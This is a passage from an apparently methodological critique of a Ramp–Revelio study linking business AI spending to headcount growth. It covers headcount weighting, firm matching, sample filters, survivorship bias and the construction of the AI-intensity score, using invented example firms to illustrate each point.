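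The five-profile minimum also matters for small firms. Kharazian and colleagues instead require a weighted headcount of at least five, which a firm can reach with only two profiles if each has a weight of 4.

### Contractors and acquired companies

Contractors, temporary staff and other contingent workers count towards a firm's headcount if their profiles name it as their employer. According to Revelio Labs' *FAQs*, this is one reason its figures often differ from those in companies' annual reports, which leave such workers out. If Alder gives a contractor a permanent job, its headcount stays the same. If it replaces a freelancer whose profile says "self-employed" with an employee, its headcount rises by one, even though no more people are doing the work. Stevens found that some firms on Ramp cut their freelance spending as they bought AI, so replacing freelancers with employees could account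 for some of the headcount growth, though nobody has measured how much. Alder's summer interns count as entry-level staff.

Revelio also treats acquired companies as if they had always belonged to the buyer. Amazon bought Whole Foods in 2017, but Revelio includes Whole Foods staff in Amazon's headcount from 2008 onwards. This avoids a sudden jump in headcount when one company buys another.

Suppose Alder grows from 50 employees to 58 over two years and also buys a firm with a steady staff of 30. Revelio counts the acquired staff at both the start and the end, so it shows growth from 80 to 88, or 10 percent. Alder grew by 16 percent without the acquisition, while a simple payroll count would show 76 percent. Revelio's figure is much closer to Alder's actual hiring but still too low, and the extra 30 people also make AI spending per employee look lower than it was. Revelio can separate subsidiaries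 on request, but Kharazian and colleagues do not say whether they used this option.

### Accuracy for the country and for a single firm

In support of the data, Kharazian and colleagues write that weighted Revelio figures closely track benchmark statistics. The benchmark they name is RPLS, which Revelio produces from the same profiles, so the match is hardly independent evidence. They may have meant the comparison between RPLS and official figures.

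Revelio Labs reports two different correlations between its monthly job changes and those in the government's survey of employers, 0.74 in one passage and 0.80 in another passage of the same document. The 0.80 figure covers January 2021 to July 2025. Revelio does not explain the difference, and one of the numbers may be left over from an earlier draft.

An outside check, the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* (March 2026), found a slightly lower correlation of 0.69 for 2022 to 2025. The correlation for the payroll company ADP was 0.80. Revelio got the direction of the monthly change right 90 percent of the time, but that was an easy test because employment was rising in most months. Its estimate was within 25 percent of the official number in only 23 percent of months.

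The correlation is also partly due to the long slowdown in US job growth, which appears in both series. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Revelio and BLS employment data both show sharp slowdown in job growth* (2026), the official three-month average fell from about 371,000 jobs a month at the end of 2021 to 31,000 at the end of 2025, while Revelio's fell from 690,000 to minus 22,000. Two series that fall this far will be strongly correlated even if they often differ in individual months. In January 2025, for example, the official average was 75,000 and Revelio's was 232,000.

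Without official figures, it is hard to tell which private source is right. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026) covers the autumn 2025 government shutdown, which delayed the official numbers. For September, ADP reported a loss of 32,000 jobs and Revelio a gain of 60,000. The brief warns that many private estimates depend on government data for their weights, as Revelio's do, so they cannot fully replace official figures.

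Even perfect national figures would say little about a firm with 20 employees, because random errors cancel out over millions of people. If people have profiles independently of one another, the standard deviation of a headcount estimate is

√( Σ (1 − p) / p )

where p is each worker's probability of having a profile and the sum runs over everyone at the firm. For Juniper this is √(12 × 0.11 + 8 × 3), or about 5 people, a quarter of its staff. For a firm with the same mix of jobs and 2,000 employees it is about 50 people, or 2.5 percent. For 20 million such workers it is 0.03 percent.

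The study averages over 1,664 high-intensity adopters, so it does not need an accurate headcount for every firm. If Juniper hires a nurse, Revelio's count will usually stay the same and sometimes rise by four, but on average it will rise by one. Errors of this kind make the results less precise but don't bias them. Averaging does not remove errors that go in the same direction at many adopters, so those are a more serious problem.

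Changes in the age of a firm's workforce could distort its estimated headcount. Raymond and Dillon note that younger people are over-represented on professional networks, and the firm-level weights that Revelio describes do not correct for age. Suppose 40 percent of older customer service agents and 60 percent of younger ones have profiles, but Revelio assumes 50 percent for everyone and so counts each profile as two people. A firm with 30 older agents would have an expected estimate of 30 × 0.4 × 2 = 24. If it replaced ten of them with younger agents, the expected estimate would rise to 20 × 0.4 × 2 + 10 × 0.6 × 2 = 28. The firm would appear to have grown by 17 percent while still employing 30 agents, and the growth would appear in the entry-level group because the seniority model uses age. There is no evidence that this happened at the AI adopters, but the national comparisons could not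 have detected it.

Raymond and Dillon made the best firm-level check, comparing Revelio's headcounts with annual reports for the 19 percent of their companies that file them. The correlation was 0.76 for workforce size and 0.58 for annual growth. Some of the mismatch arises because the reports leave out contractors. Still, a correlation of 0.58 means that growth in one source explains only about a third of the variation in the other. The companies in their sample averaged 8,284 employees, whereas the high-intensity adopters in the Ramp–Revelio study averaged 27. Profile data are usually better for large firms, so the match is probably worse for small ones.

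### Headcount is not hiring

Revelio Labs links headcount to hiring and departures with this identity:

headcount(t) = headcount(t − 1) + inflow(t) − outflow(t − 1)

Here t is a month. The formula uses the previous month's outflow because people who leave in January are still counted in January and drop out of the headcount in February. If Alder has 50 employees in January, two of whom leave that month, and three people join in February, its February headcount is 50 + 3 − 2 = 51.

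Revelio calculates the hiring rate over a year:

hiring rate(t) = 100 × (inflows over the 12 months to t) / (average headcount over the same 12 months)

The attrition rate is calculated the same way, using outflows. For a whole firm, inflows from outside are hires and outflows are departures. For a group such as entry-level staff, total flows also include moves within the firm, so a promotion out of the group counts as an outflow. Revelio Labs therefore offers a separate count of external flows.

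Entry-level headcount can rise while entry-level hiring falls. Take a firm with 100 entry-level employees that adopts AI:

| | Year before adoption | Year after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level staff at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Hires | 30 | 25 |
| Departures and promotions | 30 | 10 |
| Entry-level staff at the end | 100 | 115 |
| Hiring rate | 30% | about 23% |

Headcount rises by 15 percent although the firm hires five fewer people. A graduate applying there has a worse chance than before. The firm has grown because its junior staff are staying where they are, perhaps because they like working there, cannot find other jobs, or have stopped getting promoted.

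A small change in departures can cause this. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS)* (2026) puts the national hiring rate at 20.9 percent in October 2026 and the attrition rate at 20.7 percent, so employers were replacing about a fifth of their staff each year and barely growing. If a firm with those rates cut its attrition by five percentage points and kept its hiring rate the same, it would be about 11 percent larger after two years.

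Kharazian and colleagues report outcomes only as headcounts or shares of headcount. They point out that Revelio's data can also measure hiring and attrition, but they publish no estimates for either. Yet they write in their introduction that adoption is associated with "hiring growth", and in their conclusion that AI adopters are hiring engineers faster. The version of Kharazian's launch letter on Ramp's website is titled *Companies hire more after AI adoption*.

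The trade magazine HRD's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* reports the 12 percent entry-level figure as hiring, as Fortune did. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* gets the headcount figures right in the article, but its headline makes claims about hiring and layoffs, and headcount measures neither. A firm that dismisses ten people and hires twelve has grown by two. Kharazian and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that their results show no evidence of layoffs.

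Raymond and Dillon show that headcount and hiring can give opposite results in Revelio's data. They compared companies that eventually bought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, with companies that did not. After November 2022, the buyers' hiring of technical staff fell by about 10 percent relative to the others, while their technical headcount was about 7 percent higher. The buyers had hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022, then slowed hiring without dismissing people, so their workforces stayed larger. A researcher might have concluded from headcount alone that AI creates technical jobs, or the reverse from hiring alone, but neither comparison isolates the effect of Copilot.

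This matters most for junior workers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes Hosseini and Lichtinger's study of résumés and job postings, in which firms that adopted generative AI hired fewer junior employees after 2023 but did not lose more of their existing staff. If firms adjust mainly by hiring less, current employees may notice little change while applicants find fewer openings.

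Kharazian and colleagues could test this by publishing hires and departures separately, although profiles are a weaker source for these than for headcount. Revelio Labs finds consistently lower rates of hiring and attrition than JOLTS, the government's survey of job openings and turnover, partly because profiles miss many temporary and seasonal jobs. Both show hiring down roughly 30 percent since January 2022, but JOLTS has been largely stable since mid-2024, while Revelio's measure kept falling in 2025. Many of the months after adoption in the Ramp–Revelio study are from that period.

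## Matching the two sets of firms and choosing the sample

Ramp records spending by customer account, while Revelio records headcount by its own company identifiers. To compare AI purchases with staff numbers, Kharazian and colleagues first had to match the Ramp accounts to Revelio's companies. They then left out firms and months with too little data.

### Matching firms by web domain

The authors matched firms by web domain, the part of a website address that identifies its owner. It usually also appears after the @ sign in staff email addresses. Domains identify firms better than names do, because hundreds of firms might call themselves Summit Consulting but only one can own a given domain. Kharazian and colleagues describe four steps:

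1. They collect every domain that might belong to a Ramp customer. These come from customer records, from alias domains (other addresses the same firm uses) and from an "account-resolution layer", which is presumably the system that works out which accounts belong to the same business.
2. They look for Revelio companies with exactly the same domain.
3. If several Revelio companies share the domain, they choose one by how similar its name is and by firm size.
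4. They remove duplicates, so that each Ramp business matches at most one Revelio company and each Revelio company matches at most one Ramp business.

Suppose Revelio lists Alder's domain for both Alder Shop, which has 50 employees, and the Alder Foundation, a charity with three. If Ramp's customer is called "Alder Shop Inc.", the name identifies Alder Shop as the match. The paper uses size to break ties but does not explain whether that means choosing the larger company or the one closest to the expected size.

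Exact matching produces few false matches but misses many true ones. When clients send Revelio Labs a list of companies, Revelio weighs several identifiers, such as name, stock ticker and website, so one outdated detail doesn't necessarily prevent a match. Revelio's standard company file has only one website field. If a firm has two websites, Ramp needs to have the one Revelio lists, which is why the alias domains matter.

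### Subsidiaries, holding companies and rebrands

Suppose a care-home chain with 400 employees buys Juniper, the software firm with 20. Revelio Labs gives each subsidiary its own identifier, so the match still works if Juniper keeps its domain and its Ramp account. But if Juniper's staff switch to the chain's email addresses and Ramp updates its records, Juniper's account could match the whole chain. Since Revelio counts a subsidiary's staff as the parent's, Juniper would then appear to have 420 employees. AI spending of $600 a month would appear to be $1.43 per employee instead of $30. If Juniper then hired two people, its headcount would seem to rise by 0.5 percent instead of 10 percent.

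When a firm has a holding company, its spending and headcount data may cover different businesses. An owner of six restaurants may pay all the bills through a holding company that the staff don't list as their employer. If Revelio has recorded that the restaurants belong to the holding company, the headcount covers all six. Otherwise, it may include only the owner and a bookkeeper, making the firm too small for the study. The restaurants could also have six Ramp accounts but share one website. Unless the accounts are combined first, only one is kept under the one-to-one rule, and one restaurant's AI spending is compared with the staff of all six.

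A rebrand can prevent a match if Ramp has the new domain and Revelio still lists the old one. A more serious error occurs if Revelio treats the new name as a new company. Employees then move to it in the data one by one as they update their profiles, so a firm with a steady 30 employees appears to be growing fast. A software company might rename itself to advertise an AI product around the time it starts buying AI, and this false growth would then look like an effect of adoption. Revelio's name-linking model should prevent this, but the paper doesn't estimate how often it fails.

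Most wrong matches probably pull the estimate toward zero, because they compare a firm's AI purchases with a headcount made up mostly of people who work elsewhere. Missed matches only shrink the sample, unless the unmatched firms grew differently from the rest.

Ramp could find many of the bad matches itself by comparing employee counts. It already uses employee counts to calculate AI spending per employee for its index, and it sorts firms by size using internal and third-party data. If those sources show 20 employees at Juniper and Revelio shows 420, the match is probably wrong. The paper does not mention such a check.

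### The filters

The authors apply these filters to the matched firms:

1. A firm qualifies once it has spent at least $5,000 a month through Ramp for six consecutive months. This includes all its spending on Ramp, such as rent, advertising and travel. Once a firm has qualified, it stays qualified.
2. A qualified firm's data for a given month count only if it spent at least $5,000 through Ramp that month.
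3. Its weighted headcount must also be at least five that month.
4. To receive an intensity grade, an adopter must have adopted AI at least three months after it first qualified, and its first three months of AI spending must be in the data.

The $5,000 minimum helps exclude firms that use Ramp for only a few purchases and may pay for AI outside Ramp. It works better for small firms, because a large firm could reach the minimum with one department's travel bills while paying for its AI contracts through a bank.

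The three-month gap in the last filter ensures that the data include some months before the firm adopted AI. The requirement for three months of AI spending probably excludes almost no firms, since a firm needs three such months to count as an adopter.

The next table follows Willow, an invented architecture practice that joins Ramp in March 2023.

| Month | Total Ramp spending | AI spending | Weighted headcount | Result |
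|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $3,000 | $0 | 7 | Too little spending |
| April to June 2023 | $6,000 a month | $0 | 7 | Three months towards the six |
| July 2023 | $4,500 | $0 | 7 | Count returns to zero |
| August to December 2023 | $7,000 a month | $0 | 7 | Five months towards the six |
| January 2024 | $7,000 | $0 | 7 | Qualifies and enters the sample |
| February and March 2024 | $7,000 a month | $0 | 7 | In the sample |
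| April 2024 | $7,000 | $140 | 7 | Adopts AI, three months after qualifying |
| May to July 2024 | $7,000 a month | $140 a month | 8 | In the sample; June completes the three months of AI spending |
| August 2024 | $4,000 | $140 | 8 | Left out: too little spending |
| September 2024 to January 2025 | $7,000 a month | $140 a month | 8 | In the sample |
| February 2025 onwards | $6,000 a month | $140 a month | 4 | Left out: too few employees |

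Willow barely meets the timing rule. If it had started buying AI in March 2024, the authors would have excluded it from the main analysis. Even without a slow month like July 2023, a firm needs eight months of Ramp history before it adopts. If its first $5,000 month is January, it qualifies in June and can adopt from September.

### The final sample

The final sample has 21,559 firms, made up of 15,926 never-adopters, 3,969 low-intensity adopters and 1,664 high-intensity adopters. The data run from January 2021 to February 2026, so only firms that adopted by February 2024 can have a full 24 months of data after adoption. On average, low-intensity adopters have 14.7 months of data after adoption and high-intensity adopters have 13.4.

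The high-intensity group is meant to be the top third of adopters, but it contains only 1,664 of the 5,633 adopters in the sample, or 30 percent. One likely explanation is that the authors graded firms before applying the five-employee minimum. A firm needed only a headcount above zero to be graded, and small adopters tend to spend more per employee, so the minimum would remove a larger share of the top third than of the other adopters. If the authors began with equal thirds, the high-intensity group originally had at least 1,985 firms, half the final size of the low-intensity group. At least 320 of them, or about one in six, would then have dropped out. The paper does not mention any such loss.

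### Firms that were already buying AI

The 5,633 adopters make up 26 percent of the sample, but this is not an adoption rate. Suppose 100 firms join Ramp in early 2024. Forty already pay for AI, 15 start a year later and 45 never do. The filters remove the first 40, which leaves 15 adopters out of 60 firms, or 25 percent, while the true adoption rate among all 100 firms is 55 percent.

This exclusion probably affects many firms, because Ramp grew quickly while AI subscriptions were becoming common. Ramp built the first version of its index in spring 2025 with data from over 30,000 businesses, and by November 2026 it was using data from more than 85,000. A firm whose first $5,000 month was May 2025 or later cannot be a graded adopter, because the latest possible adoption month is December 2025.

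Excluding firms that already used AI when they joined Ramp makes sense for a before-and-after comparison, because Ramp has no records of them from before they adopted it. But this also removes start-ups that have used AI since they were founded. The study will therefore miss any that stayed small because AI did work they would otherwise have hired people to do, as well as any that grew unusually fast thanks to AI. The estimate applies to firms that were already using Ramp before they started paying for AI.

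### How shrinking firms disappear

Willow drops out of the data in February 2025, the month it lost half its staff, so the study records its growth from seven employees to eight but not its fall to four. An example with ten adopters and ten comparison firms, each starting with six employees, shows how much this could matter.

| | Adopters | Comparison firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that grow to 7 employees | 5 | 8 |
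| Firms that shrink to 3 employees | 5 | 2 |
| Change in average headcount, all ten firms | −17% | +3% |
| Change among firms still in the sample | +17% | +17% |

The adopters did 20 percentage points worse than the comparison firms, but the study would find no difference. If adopters were less likely to shrink, the same filter would hide a benefit of AI. The bias cancels out only if small firms in both groups shrink equally often.

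A firm with 50 employees that dismisses ten stays in the sample as long as it keeps spending, so the five-employee minimum hides job losses only at small firms. But the main result comes from the high-intensity adopters, which average 27 employees, and many must be smaller.

The $5,000 minimum can remove firms of any size. A struggling firm may cut its advertising and travel before it lays anyone off, so it could leave the sample before its headcount falls. Firms that close or move to another card company also leave the sample.

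In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens deliberately used a similar minimum, excluding firms that spent less than $2,500 in the third quarter of 2025 "to prevent firm exit from impacting" his analysis. That was reasonable in a study of whether firms replace freelancers with AI, because a firm that closes stops paying for both. But closures and deep cuts are among the most important outcomes in a study of employment.

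The authors could test how much this matters, because Revelio's headcounts do not depend on whether a firm still uses Ramp. They could follow adopters until February 2026 and comparison firms until they adopt AI or leave Ramp, regardless of how much the firms in either group spend. They report no such test, and no results for minimums other than $5,000 and five employees.

### Ramp's customers and other US firms

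Ramp says that software start-ups make up less than 10 percent of its active customers. Its largest customer groups are professional services, health care, software, manufacturing, construction and finance, and its customers range from Visa and Shopify to dentists' offices and churches. Ramp acknowledges that most US firms are smaller than its typical customer, and that its customers are growing faster and are keener on technology than the average business.

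*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares Ramp's figures with what large companies write about AI in their annual reports. It warns that Ramp's sample leans towards smaller companies and includes few from the S&P 500. Companies in the sample can still be larger than most US businesses, because most are tiny. A firm with 30 employees is large by that standard but very small next to a listed company.

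About 16 percent of the 21,559 firms in the linked sample have venture capital backing and another 7 percent have private equity backing, based on the combined figures for adopters and never-adopters. A third are in information, finance or professional services. Kharazian and colleagues describe their sample as a "selected, business-spend-active firm population" and say their adoption series is not nationally representative.

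Kharazian sees the skew as an advantage. He argues that Ramp's customers are the firms that others "should and will end up learning from", so their data show where business is going. That might be true of firms' software purchases, but it is much less convincing for headcount. A start-up with new funding in 2024 could use the time AI saved to expand. A family-run accounting firm that buys the same tools in 2028 may have no extra clients to serve, so it might not replace the next person who retires.

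### What outsiders can check

The paper does not report what share of Ramp's customers matched a Revelio company, how many matches needed a tie-break, or how many firms each filter removed. Ramp had more than 50,000 customers in 2026, so well over half of them are missing from the final sample. They may have been left out because they had no matching website, had too few employees, spent too little or started using AI early, and each reason would affect the result differently. A table showing how many firms remained after each step would answer most of these questions without revealing anything about individual customers. Checking a few hundred matches by hand would show how often they are wrong.

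Outside researchers can buy the workforce data but not the spending data. Revelio Labs offers academics one-off deliveries at a discount (*Workforce data designed for research*), and universities can buy a licence through Wharton Research Data Services. Ramp publishes only totals and averages, such as adoption rates by sector and firm size. An economist with a Revelio licence could therefore recalculate headcounts for thousands of companies but would not know which ones are in the study or when they adopted AI.

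The adoption rule and the spending and headcount minimums are clear enough for another payments company to apply to its own customers. Doing so would be a better test than rerunning the same data, because it would show whether the result holds for firms that do not use Ramp. The company would still need some guesswork to choose the AI vendors and break ties.

The authors may still fill in some of the gaps. EconPapers' *Ramp Economics Lab Working Papers* (2026) lists the study in a series that Kharazian maintains, so he can publish a revision at any time. In his launch letter on Ramp's website, he called the work "not final" and promised updates, but in early December 2026 Ramp still listed June as the date of the latest version.

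## Grading how intensively a firm uses AI

The 10 percent headcount gain applies only to high-intensity adopters. Whether a firm is in that group depends on three months of its AI bills and one month's headcount.

### The formula and the two groups

Kharazian and colleagues calculate each adopter's AI intensity as

AI intensity = (S(G) + S(G+1) + S(G+2)) / (3 × H(G−1))

where S(t) is the firm's AI spending in month t, G is its adoption month and H(G−1) is its headcount in the month before adoption. The result is in dollars per employee per month.

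Suppose Juniper, the invented software firm with 20 employees, pays AI bills of $300, $600 and $900 in its first three months. Its AI intensity is $1,800 / (3 × 20) = $30 per employee per month. Larch, a logistics company with 200 employees, pays the same bills, so its intensity is $1,800 / (3 × 200) = $3.

The paper ranks adopters by this score, labels the top third high-intensity, and combines the other two thirds into a low-intensity group. It doesn't explain why it combines them. A separate result for the middle third would help show whether headcount gains rise steadily with AI spending or appear only above a certain level.

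Low-intensity adopters spent an average of $2.78 per employee per month, and high-intensity adopters spent an average of $33.67. The paper does not give the boundary between the groups. If the scores roughly follow a lognormal distribution, as skewed quantities such as spending often do, the two averages imply a boundary of about $8. Juniper would then be a high-intensity adopter and Larch a low-intensity one.

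Only 29.5 percent of adopters in the final sample are high-intensity, rather than a third, probably because the five-employee minimum removed a larger share of the top third than of the other adopters.

### Why the authors chose spending per employee

The authors also tried total AI spending, share of total spending and the number of AI vendors a firm used, among other measures. They give three reasons for choosing spending per employee:

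1. It correlated closely with the use of more complex products, such as coding agents and APIs, as opposed to chat subscriptions.
2. It grades firms close to the time they adopt AI. Spending in the first three months also correlated closely with spending two years later.
3. Dividing by headcount makes firms of different sizes comparable, and using the headcount from before adoption keeps later hiring out of the denominator.

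Grading firms on their early spending prevents later hiring from raising their scores, which matters in a study of jobs. Suppose a firm with 20 employees buys each of them a $30 monthly subscription, then doubles its staff over two years for reasons unrelated to AI. Its monthly bill rises from $600 to $1,200, or from $30 to $60 per original employee. If the grade covered two years of spending, this firm would score higher because it grew, and the study would then find a link between heavy AI spending and growth that AI did not cause.

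Using only three months greatly reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the firm hires two people in each of the two months after adoption, its first three bills are $600, $660 and $720, and it scores $33 instead of $30.

The claim about complex products is harder to assess, because the authors publish neither the correlation nor a breakdown of what each group bought. Kharazian concedes that the measure may not be the ideal way to describe great AI adoption, but says it correlates with what he wanted to capture, which was whether firms pay for several models and use the most advanced tools.

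The authors also don't report headcount results for the measures they rejected, or say whether they chose their measure before seeing any headcount results. Nothing suggests they picked the measure with the most striking result, but readers can't rule it out. Publishing the estimates for the other measures would settle the question.

### Small firms score higher

The adoption rule requires at least $100 of AI spending a month regardless of firm size, so small adopters have a much higher minimum score than large ones.

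| Employees | Lowest possible score for an adopter | Monthly AI bill needed to score $33.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20.00 | $168 |
| 20 | $5.00 | $673 |
| 50 | $2.00 | $1,684 |
| 200 | $0.50 | $6,734 |

If the boundary is about $8, every adopter with ten or fewer employees is automatically high-intensity, because even $100 a month comes to at least $10 per employee. High-intensity adopters were in fact much smaller, averaging 26.7 employees before adoption, compared with 193.4 for low-intensity adopters.

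The $100 minimum only partly explains why small firms spend more on AI per employee. The same pattern appears in Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026), which covers customers that pay any amount for AI. In July 2026 the median was $22.79 per employee per month at firms with fewer than 25 employees, $9.28 at those with 25 to 99 and $3.39 at larger ones. Kharazian suggests that small firms benefit more because they may have no engineering or finance team, so AI lets them do work they would previously have had to hire people to do. Large firms may also buy AI for just one department, which lowers their spending per employee.

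The pattern may not hold outside Ramp's customers. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, surveyed US executives and found that larger firms invested the most. Their question also covered hardware, training and IT support, which large firms may be more likely to buy.

High-intensity adopters differ from low-intensity ones in other ways too. About 64 percent are in information, finance or professional services, compared with 50 percent of low-intensity adopters. Their average salary is $125,683, compared with $103,916. In the year before adoption, the median high-intensity firm grew by 8.9 percent and the median low-intensity firm by 5.4 percent. Funding probably matters too, since in Ramp's July data the median firm with venture capital spent $76.29 per employee and the median firm with private equity backing spent $7.38. But engineers make up a similar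 share of staff in both groups, at 29 percent for high-intensity firms and 27 percent for low-intensity firms.

Kharazian and colleagues compare high-intensity adopters only with later high-intensity adopters, so they don't use large low-intensity firms as controls for small high-intensity ones. The problem is their explanation for why one group grew and the other did not. They write that chat subscriptions do not seem to be enough to produce gains, and that the growing firms probably went beyond chat to coding agents, APIs and several vendors.

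The scores don't support that explanation very well. A five-person firm that buys everyone a $25 chat subscription spends $125 a month and scores $25, which probably makes it high-intensity. If Larch gives ten programmers coding agents at $150 each, it spends $1,500 a month but scores only $7.50, which probably makes it low-intensity. Even the high-intensity average of $33.67 is only $8.67 more than one $25 chat subscription per employee.

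The difference between the two groups could therefore partly reflect firm size. Ranking firms within size bands could test this, since a firm with 200 employees would be compared only with others of about that size. If the top third still grew and the rest did not, AI spending would be a much better explanation.

Ranking firms within size bands would still leave the small adopters atypical of small firms. Chase (2026) reports that most small businesses that paid for AI in July 2026 spent $50 or less that month, and the adoption rule requires twice that.

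### Spending is price times use

AI spending can rise because a firm uses more AI or because it pays more for the same amount. Use can also grow faster than spending. In the week ending 23 October 2026, Ramp customers that track their token use consumed 37.1 percent more tokens than four weeks earlier but spent only 8.9 percent more. The average price per token had therefore fallen by about 21 percent (1.089 / 1.371 = 0.79). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the same figure for the monthly fall.

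A firm that adopts AI when tokens are expensive scores higher than one that buys the same number of tokens after prices fall. A firm that finds a cheaper model for the same work also scores lower, although it may be using AI more skilfully. The ranking appears to pool adopters from all years, so the date of adoption can affect a firm's grade.

The score also doesn't show who uses the tools. Juniper's average bill of $600 could pay for a $30 chat subscription for each of its 20 employees, or for one programmer who runs coding agents all day. Its score is $30 either way, but the effects on hiring could be very different. Concentrated use is common. According to Kharazian, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, and customer support for 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June.

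The score also does not measure how well a firm uses AI, since unused subscriptions and tokens bought to serve the firm's own customers raise it.

### How one wrong headcount can look like growth

The authors use headcount in the month before adoption both as the denominator of AI intensity and as the baseline for measuring growth. If Revelio's estimate for that month is too low, the firm's intensity score will be too high, and the firm will then seem to grow as later estimates return to the correct level.

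This could easily happen at Juniper, which employs 12 engineers and 8 nurses. Two of the nurses have online profiles, and each profile counts as four people. Just before Juniper adopts AI, one of the two leaves and a nurse without a profile replaces her. Juniper still has 20 employees, but Revelio now counts 16, so Juniper's measured AI intensity becomes $600 / 16 = $37.50 instead of $30. Some months later Juniper replaces another nurse, this time with someone who has a profile. The estimate returns to 20, and Juniper seems to have grown by 25 percent since it adopted AI.

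Overcounts have the opposite effect. If three of the nurses had profiles in the month before adoption, Revelio would count 24 employees. Juniper would score $25 and later seem to shrink by 17 percent.

Undercounts and overcounts might roughly cancel out across all adopters, but not within each intensity group. An undercount makes a firm more likely to be placed in the high-intensity group, and an overcount makes it more likely to be placed in the low-intensity group. As a result, growth will look too high in the high-intensity group and too low in the low-intensity group.

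The same error affects the later adopters that serve as controls. Suppose Spruce also has a steady 20 employees and adopts AI a year after Juniper. In the month before Spruce adopts, Revelio counts only 16. Spruce is still a control for Juniper then, and it seems to have shrunk by 20 percent over a year in which Juniper seems to have grown by 25 percent, although neither firm has changed size. Both errors raise the estimated effect of AI, but Spruce's does so only in months when it is undercounted and has not yet adopted.

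A constant undercount would not create false growth, because it affects the months before and after adoption equally. If Revelio always counts 16 of Juniper's 20 employees, Juniper still scores $37.50 and may end up in the wrong group, but it does not appear to grow.

The paper does not discuss this problem, which follows from its definitions. Economists have long known about a similar problem in studies of whether small firms create the most jobs. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2010), in *Who Creates Jobs?*, explain that when researchers sort firms by starting-year employment, some look small only because of a temporary dip or a measurement error. Those firms then tend to grow, and this regression to the mean makes small firms in general appear to grow faster.

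Chicago Booth's *In Defense of Goliath* quotes the economist Steven Davis making the same point about measurement error. The problem can also arise in difference-in-differences studies. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that matching firms or people on pre-treatment outcomes can reduce bias or create it, depending on the setting.

Economists have found the distortion large in some datasets and very small in others. We can roughly estimate how large it could be here by again assuming that the scores are lognormal, with the spread that the two group averages imply. If temporary errors in headcount are typically about 10 percent, the high-intensity group would show false growth of about 0.7 percent. With errors of 25 percent, the false growth would be nearly 5 percent. Errors at the control firms would add to the distortion.

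A random error of 25 percent is realistic for a firm like Juniper, but much of it would last for years because the same people keep the same jobs and profiles. The temporary part is smaller, so this problem probably explains only a small part of the 10 percent gain.

The months before adoption offer a way to check for a temporary dip. If the count dips just before adoption, it should be higher in both earlier and later months, as in Juniper's case, where the estimate goes from 20 to 16 and back to 20. The estimated differences between adopters and controls in the earlier months would then be positive, because the authors measure every month relative to the one before adoption. If adopters were already growing faster than controls, those differences would be negative, because adopters would have been smaller in the past.

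For total headcount in the high-intensity group, three of the 11 pre-period months are flagged. The paper's table lists only the number of flags, not their signs, so readers have to look at the chart of monthly estimates. Points above zero would fit a temporary undercount. The estimate for the adoption month is only 0.003 log points, so there was no sudden rebound and large single-month errors are unlikely, but an error like Juniper's can take many months to disappear.

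Haltiwanger and colleagues reduce the problem by sorting firms on the average of their starting and ending employment. Kharazian and colleagues could divide AI spending by average headcount over several months well before adoption, while still measuring growth from the month before adoption. They could also divide by the separate employee counts that Ramp already has for its AI index. An error in Revelio's count would no longer affect both a firm's grade and its measured growth.

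### How $33.67 compares with AI spending in 2026

Ramp began publishing AI spending per employee in June 2026. In its September index, the median firm that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee a month. Among these firms, the median firm in the top tenth spent $813, and the median firm in the top hundredth spent $9,568. This means about one paying firm in 20 spent more than $813 per employee, and about one in 200 spent more than $9,568.

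| Month in 2026 | Median firm | Top tenth | Top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in June | $11.38 | $611 | $7,449 |
| July | $11.95 | $650 | $7,401 |
| August | $14.74 | $740 | $8,568 |
| September | $15.70 | $813 | $9,568 |
| October | $16.32 | $801 | $10,200 |

Ramp revises these figures as more transactions arrive. Kharazian reports that October's median was $0.93 higher than September's, which implies that Ramp has since revised September's median down to about $15.39.

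The high-intensity average of $33.67 is about twice September's median and about 4 percent of the figure for the top tenth, but these numbers describe different firms at different times. The study's figure comes from each firm's first three months of adoption, none later than February 2026, while the index includes firms that have paid for AI for years. The study also leaves out firms that spend less than $100 a month and many that were already buying AI when they joined Ramp. Because $33.67 is an average, a few very large spenders can raise it.

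Hardly any firms in the group can have been very large spenders. If $33.67 is an ordinary average, the scores of the 1,664 high-intensity adopters add up to about $56,000. At most five of them could have started out at $9,568 per employee, even if all the others had spent nothing. Kharazian says that spending rose after the first three months but did not reach thousands of dollars per employee.

The survey by Barrero and colleagues also found that a few firms spend far more than the rest. More than half of the firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, or about $17 a month, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800, or about $233 a month. Even after the researchers capped the most extreme answers, the employment-weighted average was $2,068 for 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee, and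 manufacturers nearly $900.

The survey's median is close to Ramp's, but this may be a coincidence, since the survey counts more kinds of spending. The figures for the top tenth are not comparable, because the survey reports the minimum planned spending in that group, while Ramp reports the group's median.

Ramp's summary of the study blurs the difference between the study's high-intensity adopters and today's biggest AI spenders. In the *Business Spending Report*, Ramp lists as a key finding that companies investing heavily in AI grew headcount by 10.2 percent. It then says that heavy adopters have much higher budgets per employee, citing more than $7,400 a month for the top 1 percent. The firms that grew in the study initially spent less than half a percent of that amount per employee.

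## Choosing the firms to compare adopters with

Nobody can observe how many people a firm would have employed if it had not bought AI. Kharazian and colleagues estimate that number from the growth of other firms, so the 10 percent gain depends on which firms they chose.

### Why never-adopters are a poor control group

The 5,633 adopters in the sample already differed from the 15,926 never-adopters before buying any AI, so the never-adopters are a flawed control group.

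| | Never-adopters | Adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Median headcount | 26.8 | 46.8 |
| Firms with venture capital backing | 9.5% | 34.0% |
| Firms with private equity backing | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| Engineers as a share of staff | 18.6% | 26.8% |
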